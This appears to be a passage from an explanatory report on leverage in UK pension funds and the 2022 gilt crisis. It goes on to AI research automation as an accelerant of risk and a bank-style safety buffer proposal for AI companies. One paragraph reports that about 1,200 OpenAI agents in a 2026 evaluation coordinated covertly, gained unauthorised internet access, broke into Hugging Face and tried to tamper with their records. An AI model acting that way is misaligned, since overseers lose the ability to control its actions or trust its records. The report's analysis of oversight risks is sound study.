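| At the start | 60 | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| Yields rise 100 basis points | 48 | 40 | 8 | 6 |
| Fund sells 24 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| Yields rise another 50 | 21.6 | 16 | 5.6 | 3.9 |
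| Fund sells 4.8 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 5.6 | 3 |

The sales also shrink the hedge, from 60% of the scheme's liabilities to 23%. If yields then return to their starting point, the liabilities go back to 100, but the scheme no longer owns most of the gilts that would have recovered with them. Its deficit is then about 18, up from 10 at the start.

### September and October 2022

On Thursday 22 September 2022 the Bank of England raised its interest rate and confirmed that it would start selling its gilts. Long-term yields rose by about 20 basis points. The next day the government announced a "mini-budget" of large tax cuts, and yields rose by another 30. On Monday the 30-year yield rose by another 50. LDI managers warned the Bank that they might have to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts in a short time. Investors had recently been trading about £12 billion of them a day.

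The 30-year gilt yield fell by 20 basis points on Tuesday morning and then rose by 67 before the evening. Over four days, it rose more than twice as far as in any similar period since 2000. Several fund managers told the Bank of England that some of their funds would probably owe more than they owned and would have to start winding up the next day. The banks that had lent to those funds would then have sold the gilts they held as collateral.

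Late on Wednesday morning, the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts until 14 October. The 30-year yield fell by more than 100 basis points that day. According to Alexander, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) in *Financial stability buy/sell tools*, the Bank offered to buy up to £5 billion on each of 13 working days, or £65 billion in total, but only at prices that were still fairly distressed. In the first six auctions, it bought £3.7 billion of the £10.4 billion that investors offered. It doubled the daily limit for the final week and added inflation-linked gilts on 11 October. In the end it bought £19.3 billion, less than a third of its original offer, and by 12 January 2023 it had sold everything.

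The mini-budget would have pushed gilt yields up even without LDI funds. To isolate the effect of LDI selling, *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) compares gilts of similar maturity that LDI funds held in large and small amounts. At the peak of the crisis, the heavily held gilts were about 7% cheaper. The paper estimates from this gap that LDI selling caused about half of the total fall in gilt prices. The same economists' working paper, *Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), estimates a discount of around 10% and also attributes about half of the fall to LDI selling.

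The 7% is probably an underestimate, because forced sales of one gilt also lower the price of others, which the comparison does not capture. The "half" is a rougher figure. The economists attribute the rest of the fall to fiscal policy, but the Bank's own plan to sell gilts, confirmed the day before, may have contributed. Nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen if the Bank had not intervened.

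### Why the money did not arrive

The pension schemes had plenty of money, and LDI funds' debt never exceeded 15% to 20% of the combined assets of the funds and their schemes. Pinter and colleagues blame the separation between funds and schemes, and give the example of a scheme that has £100 and wants £150 of gilts. If the scheme borrows £50 itself, a 20% fall in prices leaves it with £120 of gilts against £50 of debt, and its lender has no reason to worry. If it instead puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 to buy the same gilts, the same fall leaves the fund with £120 of gilts and £120 of debt. The scheme still has £70 in cash, but the fund's lenders have no claim on it, and trustees may need time to approve a transfer.

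Pooled funds, which invest for many pension schemes, had to collect money from all of them. By the end of October they had sold about 11 percentage points more of their gilts than comparable funds with a single investor. The three economists conclude that excessive leverage was probably not the core problem and that regulators should bring the schemes and their funds closer together.

Evidence from Ireland, where many of the funds are based, points more to leverage as the cause. The Central Bank of Ireland cites research showing that Irish LDI funds accounted for 30% of net sales by all LDI funds, and that the funds with the thinnest buffers did most of this selling. The two explanations are compatible, since a fund with a multiple of 5 can be safe if its owners can send money within an hour, and one with a multiple of 2 can fail if they take a month. The simplest remedy also faces a legal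 obstacle. UK schemes can generally borrow in their own name only for short-term cash needs, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the article by Pinter and colleagues.

### The 250-basis-point standard

In March 2023 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) derives the number in two parts:

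- About 170 basis points for a severe shock to the whole market, the largest five-day rise in 30-year inflation-linked yields that staff would expect once in 100 years. This is close to what happened in September 2022.
- About 80 basis points for risks particular to each fund, so that it can keep operating while it waits for new money. This is the 99.8th percentile of five-day moves over the previous ten years.

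Both parts use five days because the Bank thinks schemes should be able to deliver collateral within that time. Funds whose investors need longer should prepare for a larger shock. Each fund also needs an operational margin above the 250 basis point minimum, so that day-to-day volatility doesn't push it below that level. The Bank expected this to bring the total close to the 300 to 400 basis points that funds were already holding under temporary guidance.

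The standard implies a different leverage limit for each fund. A fund with a multiple of λ loses all its equity when its gilts fall by 1/λ. If their price falls by D% for each percentage point rise in yield, the highest multiple at which the fund survives a 2.5-point rise is roughly 100/(2.5 × D).

| Price fall per percentage point of yield | Highest multiple under a 250-point shock |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
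| 13% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 8 |

These estimates assume that gilt prices fall in proportion to the rise in yields, but real prices fall somewhat less when the rise is large. A single leverage cap of 2 would have been needlessly strict for funds with short bonds, while a cap of 8 would have let funds with long bonds fail after yields rose by about 60 basis points.

The weak point of the resilience standard is the size of the shock it assumes. In 2018 the Financial Policy Committee tested whether large pension schemes could meet margin calls after a sudden rise of 100 basis points. Cunliffe notes that other tests also assumed at most 100, and the largest daily rise on record was then 29. These tests were reasonable given the data, but the real shock in 2022 was 160. The 2023 figure of 250 relies heavily on that single event, in which about half of the price fall came from the funds' own selling. If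 the standard works, a similar shock should be smaller in future, so 250 may be cautious. It could also be too low, because the next shock could be larger than the last.

The Bank of England could not impose the standard itself because it has no direct authority over pension schemes or LDI funds, and most of the funds are based abroad. It therefore asked the Pensions Regulator to specify which funds UK trustees may invest in. Ireland went further in 2024 and required its sterling LDI funds to maintain a buffer of 300 basis points.

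### What it cost and how the funds fared

The Bank acknowledged that the extra liquidity has a cost but did not estimate it. The invented scheme gives a rough estimate. Under the 250-point standard, its LDI fund would be limited to a multiple of 2, so it would need 30 of equity to hold the same 60 of gilts. The scheme would have to sell 10 of shares to repay debt. If shares earn 3 percentage points a year more than the debt costs, the scheme gives up 0.3 a year, or a third of 1% of its assets. The forced sales in the example cost it about 8. On these figures, the buffer pays for itself if it prevents one such episode every 26 years, without counting any harm to others.

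LDI funds have since withstood several gilt sell-offs. They remained resilient when yields rose in January 2025, according to The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight* (2025). They faced a harder test after war broke out in the Middle East in late February 2026. Hedge funds sold about twice as many gilts as pension funds and insurers had sold before the Bank intervened in 2022, though the 2022 sales carried 80% as much interest-rate risk because those bonds had longer maturities. The market kept working, and the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) partly attributes this to the LDI funds' larger buffers. The hedge funds also spread their sales over a month, whereas most of the damage in 2022 came within a week. Slower adjustment also made the system much safer in the simulations by Aymanns and colleagues.

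The rule is only part of the explanation. Between the end of 2021 and March 2025, the LDI market shrank from about £1.5 trillion to £0.7 trillion, and the average duration of its exposure, which measures sensitivity to yields, fell from about 20 years to 13. Multiplying market size by duration suggests that a given rise in yields now causes about 70% smaller losses. Much of this decline came from higher interest rates, which reduced pension schemes' deficits and so their need to borrow. The 2026 shock to long-term yields was also smaller than the one in 2022. In the first days of the 2026 shock, firms outside banking faced about £0.4 billion of margin calls on interest-rate derivatives, compared with about £13 billion in 2022.

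Funds have also hardly had to use their buffers. Irish rules let a fund report an average buffer below 300 basis points in one month out of four, and the central bank can suspend the requirement in a market-wide shock. By April 2026 no fund had used the monthly allowance. The UK's Pensions Regulator expects schemes to refill a depleted buffer within five days, which could force them to sell other assets. Most would first sell other bonds or diversified funds, and the regulator warns that many might try to sell similar assets at once.

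### Hedge funds and the Treasury basis trade

The largest leveraged position in government bonds today belongs to hedge funds. In the Treasury basis trade, a fund buys a US government bond with money borrowed through repo and sells a futures contract, which commits it to deliver such a bond later at a fixed price. It does this when the futures price is slightly too high relative to the bond, and it earns the difference minus its borrowing costs. If that gain is 0.1% of the bond's price, a leverage multiple of 50 turns it into a 5% return on the fund's own money. Changes in interest rates hardly affect the profit, because a loss on one side offsets a gain on the other. But the fund must keep renewing its repo loans, and if the futures price rises, it owes cash immediately, while its gain on the bond exists only on paper. If lenders or the futures exchange demand more margin, the fund may have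 to sell its bonds.

Funds unwinding this trade added to the rush to sell Treasuries in March 2020. Bond markets came under strain again in April 2025, when the United States announced broad new tariffs. The Federal Reserve found that liquidity in Treasuries worsened but trading remained orderly, according to investingLive's *Feds Semi-annual survey* (2025). But the Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), writes in *Gilt edged resilience* that "we came close then" and that conditions could have worsened if the US had not paused the tariffs.

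Basis trades reached about $830 billion in September 2025, almost double their pre-pandemic peak, according to Hedgeweek's *Fed paper highlights basis trade as key driver*. Growth stalled in 2026. *Basis trade retreat spurs shift into new rate bets* (Chavez-Dreyfuss and Sen, 2026) attributes this to higher financing costs and to the looser bank rules, which let banks hold more Treasuries and so narrowed the price gaps.

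The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* reports that hedge funds' leverage nonetheless stayed at record highs because other trades largely replaced the basis trade. Many funds moved into swap-spread trades, which bet on the gap between Treasury yields and the rates on interest-rate swaps. These positions reached $305 billion by September 2025 and carry considerably more risk per dollar than basis trades. A rule that covered only the basis trade would not have applied to them.

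In Britain, hedge funds' net repo borrowing against gilts fell by about 40% from £100 billion during the spring 2026 sell-off, then recovered to £85 billion by late June. It has since declined somewhat, according to the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), but the Bank still considers the funds' leverage high.

### Minimum haircuts and central clearing

Repo lenders call initial margin a haircut. A fund can reach a multiple of 50 with a 2% haircut, and if the haircut is zero, the loan itself sets no limit. In the part of the gilt repo market that is not centrally cleared, about half of haircuts are zero. Breeden suspects that competition between banks is one reason. Competition was also one reason Credit Suisse cut Archegos's margins.

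A very low haircut also leaves room for a sharp rise. In a stress exercise run by the Bank, many banks said they would raise haircuts on new loans, often doubling them. If a haircut goes from 1% to 2%, a fund that has borrowed as much as it could must sell half its bonds. A minimum haircut of 2% in normal times would have kept the fund smaller from the start and might have made the increase unnecessary.

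Under central clearing, a clearing house stands between borrower and lender, collects margin from both, and sets a dealer's loans off against its borrowing. The loans then take up less of the dealer's balance sheet, so it can keep trading for longer in a crisis. Bank of England research estimates that clearing all gilt repo in March 2020 would have cut UK dealers' affected exposures by 40%. But it would have raised their average leverage ratio by only 0.03 percentage points, so the effect on a bank as a whole is small.

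Most firms that responded to the Bank's proposals opposed mandatory clearing and minimum haircuts, citing cost and a lack of infrastructure, according to AIMA, a hedge fund industry body. Some argued that a zero haircut is safe when the bank holds margin against the client's whole portfolio. Breeden replies that only a few large dealers formally offer such margining across different bond products. If margin for the whole portfolio is already adequate, a minimum haircut on one part of it should also add little to the total. Firms also objected that clearing houses raise margins in a crisis. They do, but private lenders also raised margins on LDI funds in 2022. The Bank plans to publish its preferred package in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England considers new safeguards for gilt repo market* (2026).

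### The Financial Stability Board's recommendations

These proposals are part of a wider international effort. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from the major economies, published nine recommendations on leverage outside banks in July 2025. It asked national authorities to monitor this leverage, fix gaps in their data and choose from a broad set of measures. These include minimum haircuts, margin requirements, central clearing, direct limits on a fund's leverage, and extra charges for concentrated positions. The FSB also wants lenders to demand more information from leveraged clients, and regulators to treat similar risks alike and share data across borders.

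The recommendations are not binding and contain no numerical limit. Britain has so far consulted on two of the measures they list. The United States is preparing to require central clearing of many Treasury trades and repo loans, but it adopted that rule in 2023, before the FSB reported. The British and Irish standards for LDI funds also predate the recommendations. None of these measures limits a hedge fund's total leverage.

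### Caps, buffers and emergency lenders

A cap on the leverage multiple is easy to check and does not require predicting the next shock. But it treats a two-year bond and a thirty-year bond alike, so a fund at its cap can take more risk by buying longer bonds. It can also force sales after a price fall, unless it applies only to new purchases, as the US margin requirement does. A buffer sized to a shock adjusts to each fund's risk, and it can absorb losses without a sale if regulators let funds use it. But it depends on an estimate of the shock's size, which was badly wrong in 2018.

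Regulators have to decide what happens in a shock larger than the one they planned for. Requiring every fund to survive any conceivable rise in yields would all but prohibit borrowing. If a central bank is ready to act, regulators can require funds to withstand a 1-in-100-year shock and leave anything worse to the central bank. But funds will hold smaller buffers if they expect a rescue. Alexander and colleagues therefore argue that private buffers must come first, and that a central bank should intervene rarely, for a limited time and at unattractive prices.

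Central banks prefer lending to buying assets, because a borrower keeps its assets and the risk that comes with them. The Bank of England considered lending in 2022 but decided against it, since the LDI funds needed to reduce their debt and a loan would have added to it. It has since worked on a facility to lend directly to pension funds and some other institutions, according to Pensions Expert's *What the next gilts market shock could look like*. Such a loan would help a scheme that is short of cash but do little for a fund that already has too much debt.

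The rescue worked under unusually good conditions. The pension schemes behind the funds could pay, the gilts were sound, and the Bank could create as many pounds as it needed. It therefore had to buy only £19.3 billion of bonds and could sell them within four months. A central bank can give investors time to find money or buyers, but it cannot reverse a permanent loss.

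## AI research automation as an accelerant of other risks

In the 2022 gilt crisis, forced sales by pension schemes' funds roughly doubled a price fall that had begun for other reasons. AI research automation may similarly worsen dangers that have other causes. It could bring forward AI systems that help people release a virus or attack a power grid, as well as systems that help prevent such attacks. By late 2026 AI systems were doing much of the research work at the leading companies, and one of them, Anthropic, was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Nobody knows yet whether this acceleration will cause further acceleration.

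### How much of the work AI does

Building a leading AI model takes both engineering and research, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineering includes writing code and overseeing training, while research includes deciding which experiments are worth trying. AI systems can help with either kind of work or take it over, so automation is a matter of degree.

Most of the figures on AI research automation come from AI companies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The paper's many co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of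 Anthropic.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The intern is not very reliable, though. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the delegated tasks that take a person two to four hours.

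None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work at Anthropic took no human time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. In a July note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, makes a similar calculation for code. Anthropic's researchers were producing eight times as much code as before. If coding used to take half their time, then under METR's simplest model their total output would be 2.8 times as high, which is the square root of eight.

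Asking researchers directly doesn't help much. In May, METR (2026) judged that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about the risk, partly because it was small and people find it hard to estimate how much AI speeds them up. Experiments have become difficult too. In February, METR (2026) reported that many software developers had refused to join a study because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured gain too small.

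### Whether progress has sped up

The best evidence comes from METR staff who worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. On an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to Globaia. (Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems.)

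Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the same document was just below two, and the company thought a higher figure plausible.

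Other evidence points to a smaller speed-up or none. IFP, a Washington think tank, reports that as of August 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI's own benchmark tests showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities. METR's estimate also drops to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

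Part of the disagreement is about which models to count. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump when the company introduced Claude Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out. Independent testers mostly see released models, so they would be late to notice an acceleration inside a company.

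Progress can also double in pace for reasons other than automation. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies train these models on tasks with checkable answers, so Epoch AI cautions that the gain may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. METR's baseline starts at about the same time, so the doubling at Anthropic is in addition to most of that earlier speedup. The doubling at Anthropic probably happened, but the evidence for a similar acceleration across the industry is much weaker.

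*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that if AI did double Anthropic's pace of progress, it sped up the researchers about tenfold. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capabilities come from better software and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, software must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about ten. This is very uncertain, but staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about twelve.

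### The feedback loop

Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. The loop can run quickly in software because a company can deploy an improved system almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture.

Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers, and automation could multiply that workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and today's models use about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher one working day. If AI systems matched the best human researchers while using the same computing power per task as today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million such researchers. The paper allows for a tenfold error in either direction.

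A larger workforce speeds up progress only if it grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues express this in an equation:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress more labour brings and is unrelated to leverage. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β).

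The outcome depends on the returns to research effort, r, which equals λ divided by β. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one slower and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of how fast software improvements double training efficiency. The table shows the months needed to reach each number of doublings, with two lower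 values of r for comparison.

| Doublings | r = 0.78 | r = 1 | r = 1.39 | Pace at r = 1.39, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 5 | 42 | 22.5 | 14 | 3.9 times |
| 7 | 82 | 31.5 | 16 | 6.6 times |
| 9 | 151 | 40.5 | 17 | 11 times |

At the estimated r, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. At an r of 0.78, the same nine doublings take more than twelve years. Both periods begin when AI does all of the research, which it did not do at any company in late 2026. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

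The data cannot rule out the slow case. The 90% intervals for the three subfields run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of them include values well below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which would make the true r lower. The true r could also be higher, because the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could bias their estimates of r in either direction.

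The size of λ is also suspicious. Economists usually assume that it is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the workforce more than doubles progress. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, reaching a tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17.

### Four frictions

Of the four frictions, r measures only diminishing returns. The calculation leaves out limited computing power, tasks that AI cannot do, and processes that take a fixed amount of time.

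Researchers test ideas by training trial models. If computing power and labour are substitutes, a company with more researchers can think harder and run fewer experiments. If they are complements, the extra researchers wait for computers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in their basic estimate, but complements when they accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models.

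A formula shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose labour and computing power initially matter equally, and the company adds labour but no computing power. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. The three values here are invented.

| Research labour | Elasticity 0.5 (complements) | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times the output | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
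| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times | 266 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could more than double the output. Cotra's calculation uses the middle column. More efficient software would not necessarily remove the limit. It reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but it also makes the leading models effectively larger, and if useful experiments have to grow with them, the company gains nothing. Researchers can already learn something about large models from very small ones, so experiments may not need to keep up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI researchers also need computing power to run. Training new models requires it too, and training data may run short, especially in fields such as biology where nobody can check an answer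 quickly.

As AI takes over more research tasks, the tasks it cannot do increasingly limit the speed of research. If people still had to do 10% of the work at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast, however quickly AI did the other 90%. In a recent theoretical paper, Tom Davidson and colleagues find that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. But there is little data on which tasks will stay hard for AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

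*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) examines the effect of slow processes. In the equation above, an improvement feeds back into research instantly. At an r of 1.39, the doublings get shorter so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 19 months. Nobody expects infinite progress, so this result suggests that the equation leaves something out. Ord adds the generation time, which is the time it takes to go once round the loop. If the generation time is fixed, progress can still become extremely fast, but it cannot approach infinity at any finite date. That would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

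Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the table, the third doubling takes only 2.6 months, so from then on each training run would have to deliver more than one doubling, or companies would have to improve existing models without retraining them, which they can already do to some extent. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the generation time cannot shrink any further. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that such growth usually levels off into an S-shaped curve, but that nobody knows where this would happen for AI research.

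These frictions make infinite or instant progress implausible, but they don't rule out progress at several times today's pace for a year or two, which would be enough to matter for most of the risks.

### How a faster pace could do harm

The simplest harm is losing time to prepare. Suppose that at today's pace, AI systems able to help someone engineer a dangerous virus and AI systems able to break into some important software are both 24 months away. A vaccine would take 6 months to design and 12 months to manufacture and distribute, and securing the software would take 18 months of programming. Suppose also that work on both defences starts now, and that AI speeds up the design and the programming but not the manufacturing.

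| Months from now | Today's pace | Twice the pace | Ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities arrive | 24 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Vaccine is ready | 18 | 15 | 12.6 |
| Secure software is ready | 18 | 9 | 1.8 |

At today's pace, both defences are ready six months early. At twice the pace, the vaccine is three months late, but the software is still on time. At ten times the pace, the software is ready less than three weeks early, and many organisations take longer than that to install an update. Chan and colleagues draw the same contrast between a virus, which spreads by itself, and a vaccine, which people have to manufacture and give to one recipient after another.

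Automation can also weaken human oversight. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful goals could then pass those goals on to its successors. Companies could use other AI systems as overseers, but they do not yet know how to do this reliably. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take security tests separately coordinated over a makeshift message board. They gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This happened during an evaluation, without any intelligence explosion, so it shows that control is already imperfect, though not how much worse it would become with more automation.

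Automating AI research could also concentrate power. If research sped up tenfold, a company three months ahead of its competitor would lead by what now takes 30 months of progress. The same applies to countries, and a rival that expects to fall hopelessly behind may threaten or attack first. A company could also keep its best systems for internal use, where governments and the public would know little about them. Competitors might still copy new methods quickly enough to limit the gap.

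IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. The loss of preparation time follows most directly from faster progress, while the other two risks depend more on what companies and governments do with the systems they build.

### The benefits it would also speed up

Faster AI progress would also bring benefits sooner. Chan and colleagues expect that medical cures and new manufacturing technologies could arrive years or decades earlier. A treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year would save 100,000 more people for each year sooner it arrived, so slowing AI progress would mean that some people die who would otherwise have lived, even if nobody can identify them.

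Slow steps limit these gains, as they limit vaccines. If a drug takes two years to design and eight to test and approve, doubling the speed of design brings it forward by only one year. Benefits that consist of software can arrive much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost $1,000 within ten years. Better algorithms account for about a threefold gain each year, and better hardware accounts for the rest. If automation made algorithms improve twice as fast, the same fall in cost would take a little over five years. Hospitals, schools and small companies could then afford work that only the richest companies can pay for today, and so could criminals.

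Defences would improve as well. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher, and that more capable systems could help secure critical infrastructure. There is already some evidence for this. According to IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open AI safety problem by 97% in one experiment, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The models had a score to try to raise, but much safety research has none, for instance when the question is whether a system is hiding its goals, and automation may help less there.

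Better defences could make the world more stable. In computer security, a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it for everyone. AI could also help governments and citizens understand new risks and agree on a response. If progress is fastest in narrow fields such as mathematics, society may get useful tools well before it has to deal with systems that outperform people at everything.

Whether automation raises or lowers other risks depends on which kinds of work it speeds up most. Ord thinks it would probably accelerate the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, because society's ability to understand and respond improves more slowly than software. But companies choose what their automated researchers work on. A company that assigned a much larger share of them to safety could speed up safety research more than capabilities research, although competition discourages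 this.

### The comparison with leverage

Leverage enlarges losses whatever their source, and research automation similarly increases risks whatever their source. If it doubles the pace of AI progress, there is less time to prepare for engineered viruses, cyberattacks and dangers that nobody has thought of. Both also enlarge gains, since borrowing magnifies profits and faster progress brings treatments sooner. Both can also cause harm of their own, because leverage can lead to forced sales and automation can weaken oversight.

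Leverage, however, multiplies the size of a loss, whereas the direct effect of automation is to make new capabilities arrive sooner. In the example, the virus is no deadlier when the pace doubles, and it does more damage only because it arrives before the vaccine. Doubling the pace does no damage in the software case. The harm from a faster pace therefore depends on how much spare time the defences have, and a small increase in speed can take it from nothing to very large.

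Automation may also compound. The closest financial parallel is pyramiding, which forced sales can undo within days, as they did at Archegos. A bank can also repay its debts and return to its old multiple. A loop in AI research would slow down once r fell below 1 or computing power ran short, but it would not reverse, because researchers would still know the training methods they had discovered.

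Leverage is also much easier to calculate than the effect of automation, at least for anyone who can see a firm's full accounts. The effect of automation is the difference between actual progress and the progress people would have made without AI, and nobody can observe the second. Even with staff inside Anthropic, METR could not estimate the overall acceleration precisely, let alone the part caused by AI.

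## A proposal for bank-style safety buffers at AI companies

A supervisor can calculate a bank's leverage from its accounts, but AI companies have no accounts showing how much harm their systems could do. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes estimating this potential harm with three scores. ("Macro-prudential" rules protect a whole financial system, whereas most bank rules protect one firm at a time.) Safety requirements would rise with the estimated danger, much as a bank's capital requirement rises with its risk-weighted assets. The scheme covers the AI systems that companies use internally for research, testing and production. These are often the most capable versions, and most existing rules apply only once a company releases a product.

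### Six bank rules and their counterparts

Mehta gives six mechanisms from the Basel III standards for banks a counterpart in AI.

| Banks | AI companies |
|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital requirements | Safety requirements that depend on the three scores |
| Extra requirements for systemically important banks | Strictest rules for the leading AI companies and major computing providers |
| Capital buffer that rises in credit booms | Requirements that tighten when capability surges |
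| Public disclosure | Published figures on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
| "Living wills" for winding up a failed bank | Plans for shutting down or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical staff at central banks | A government unit with the expertise to check companies' claims |

The leverage ratio is not among the six. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also borrows the second mechanism, suggesting obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance.

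Alongside the requirements, companies and outside testers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to expert groups with response plans ready. The clearing house could notice, for example, that the same trick gets round safeguards at two companies. Participation would be voluntary at first, and the US agencies that Mehta suggests for the job have no power to demand reports.

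### The three scores

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the computing power used to train the model. "Effective" computing power is usually adjusted for better algorithms, though Mehta gives no method for this. A is the model's autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, meaning the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the most widely deployed model.

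The second score measures red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find its weaknesses. Mehta multiplies each testing group's hours by one weight for its independence from the company and another for its access to the model, then adds up the results. The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, 0.7 for those who can retrain it, 0.4 for those who can only send it many queries, and 0.2 for those with ordinary outside access.

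The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to mislead it or give it long tasks in unfamiliar conditions. A model scores well if it keeps refusing dangerous requests, following its rules and using its tools with restraint.

### How the scores set requirements

Mehta's worked example is Model X, a hypothetical research agent that about 400 researchers use inside a leading company. Its training took 3 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Its autonomy is 0.70 (plausible range 0.55 to 0.85) because it has broad access to tools but can't deploy code by itself. Its reach is 0.15 (range 0.10 to 0.25), which is higher than an isolated model's because it writes to a code pipeline that feeds other systems.

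The central estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed only part of the model's tool access, so the regulator uses the top of each range:

3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 = 6.4 × 10^25

The top tier begins at 5 × 10^25, so partial disclosure has put Model X into it. The testing score works out as follows:

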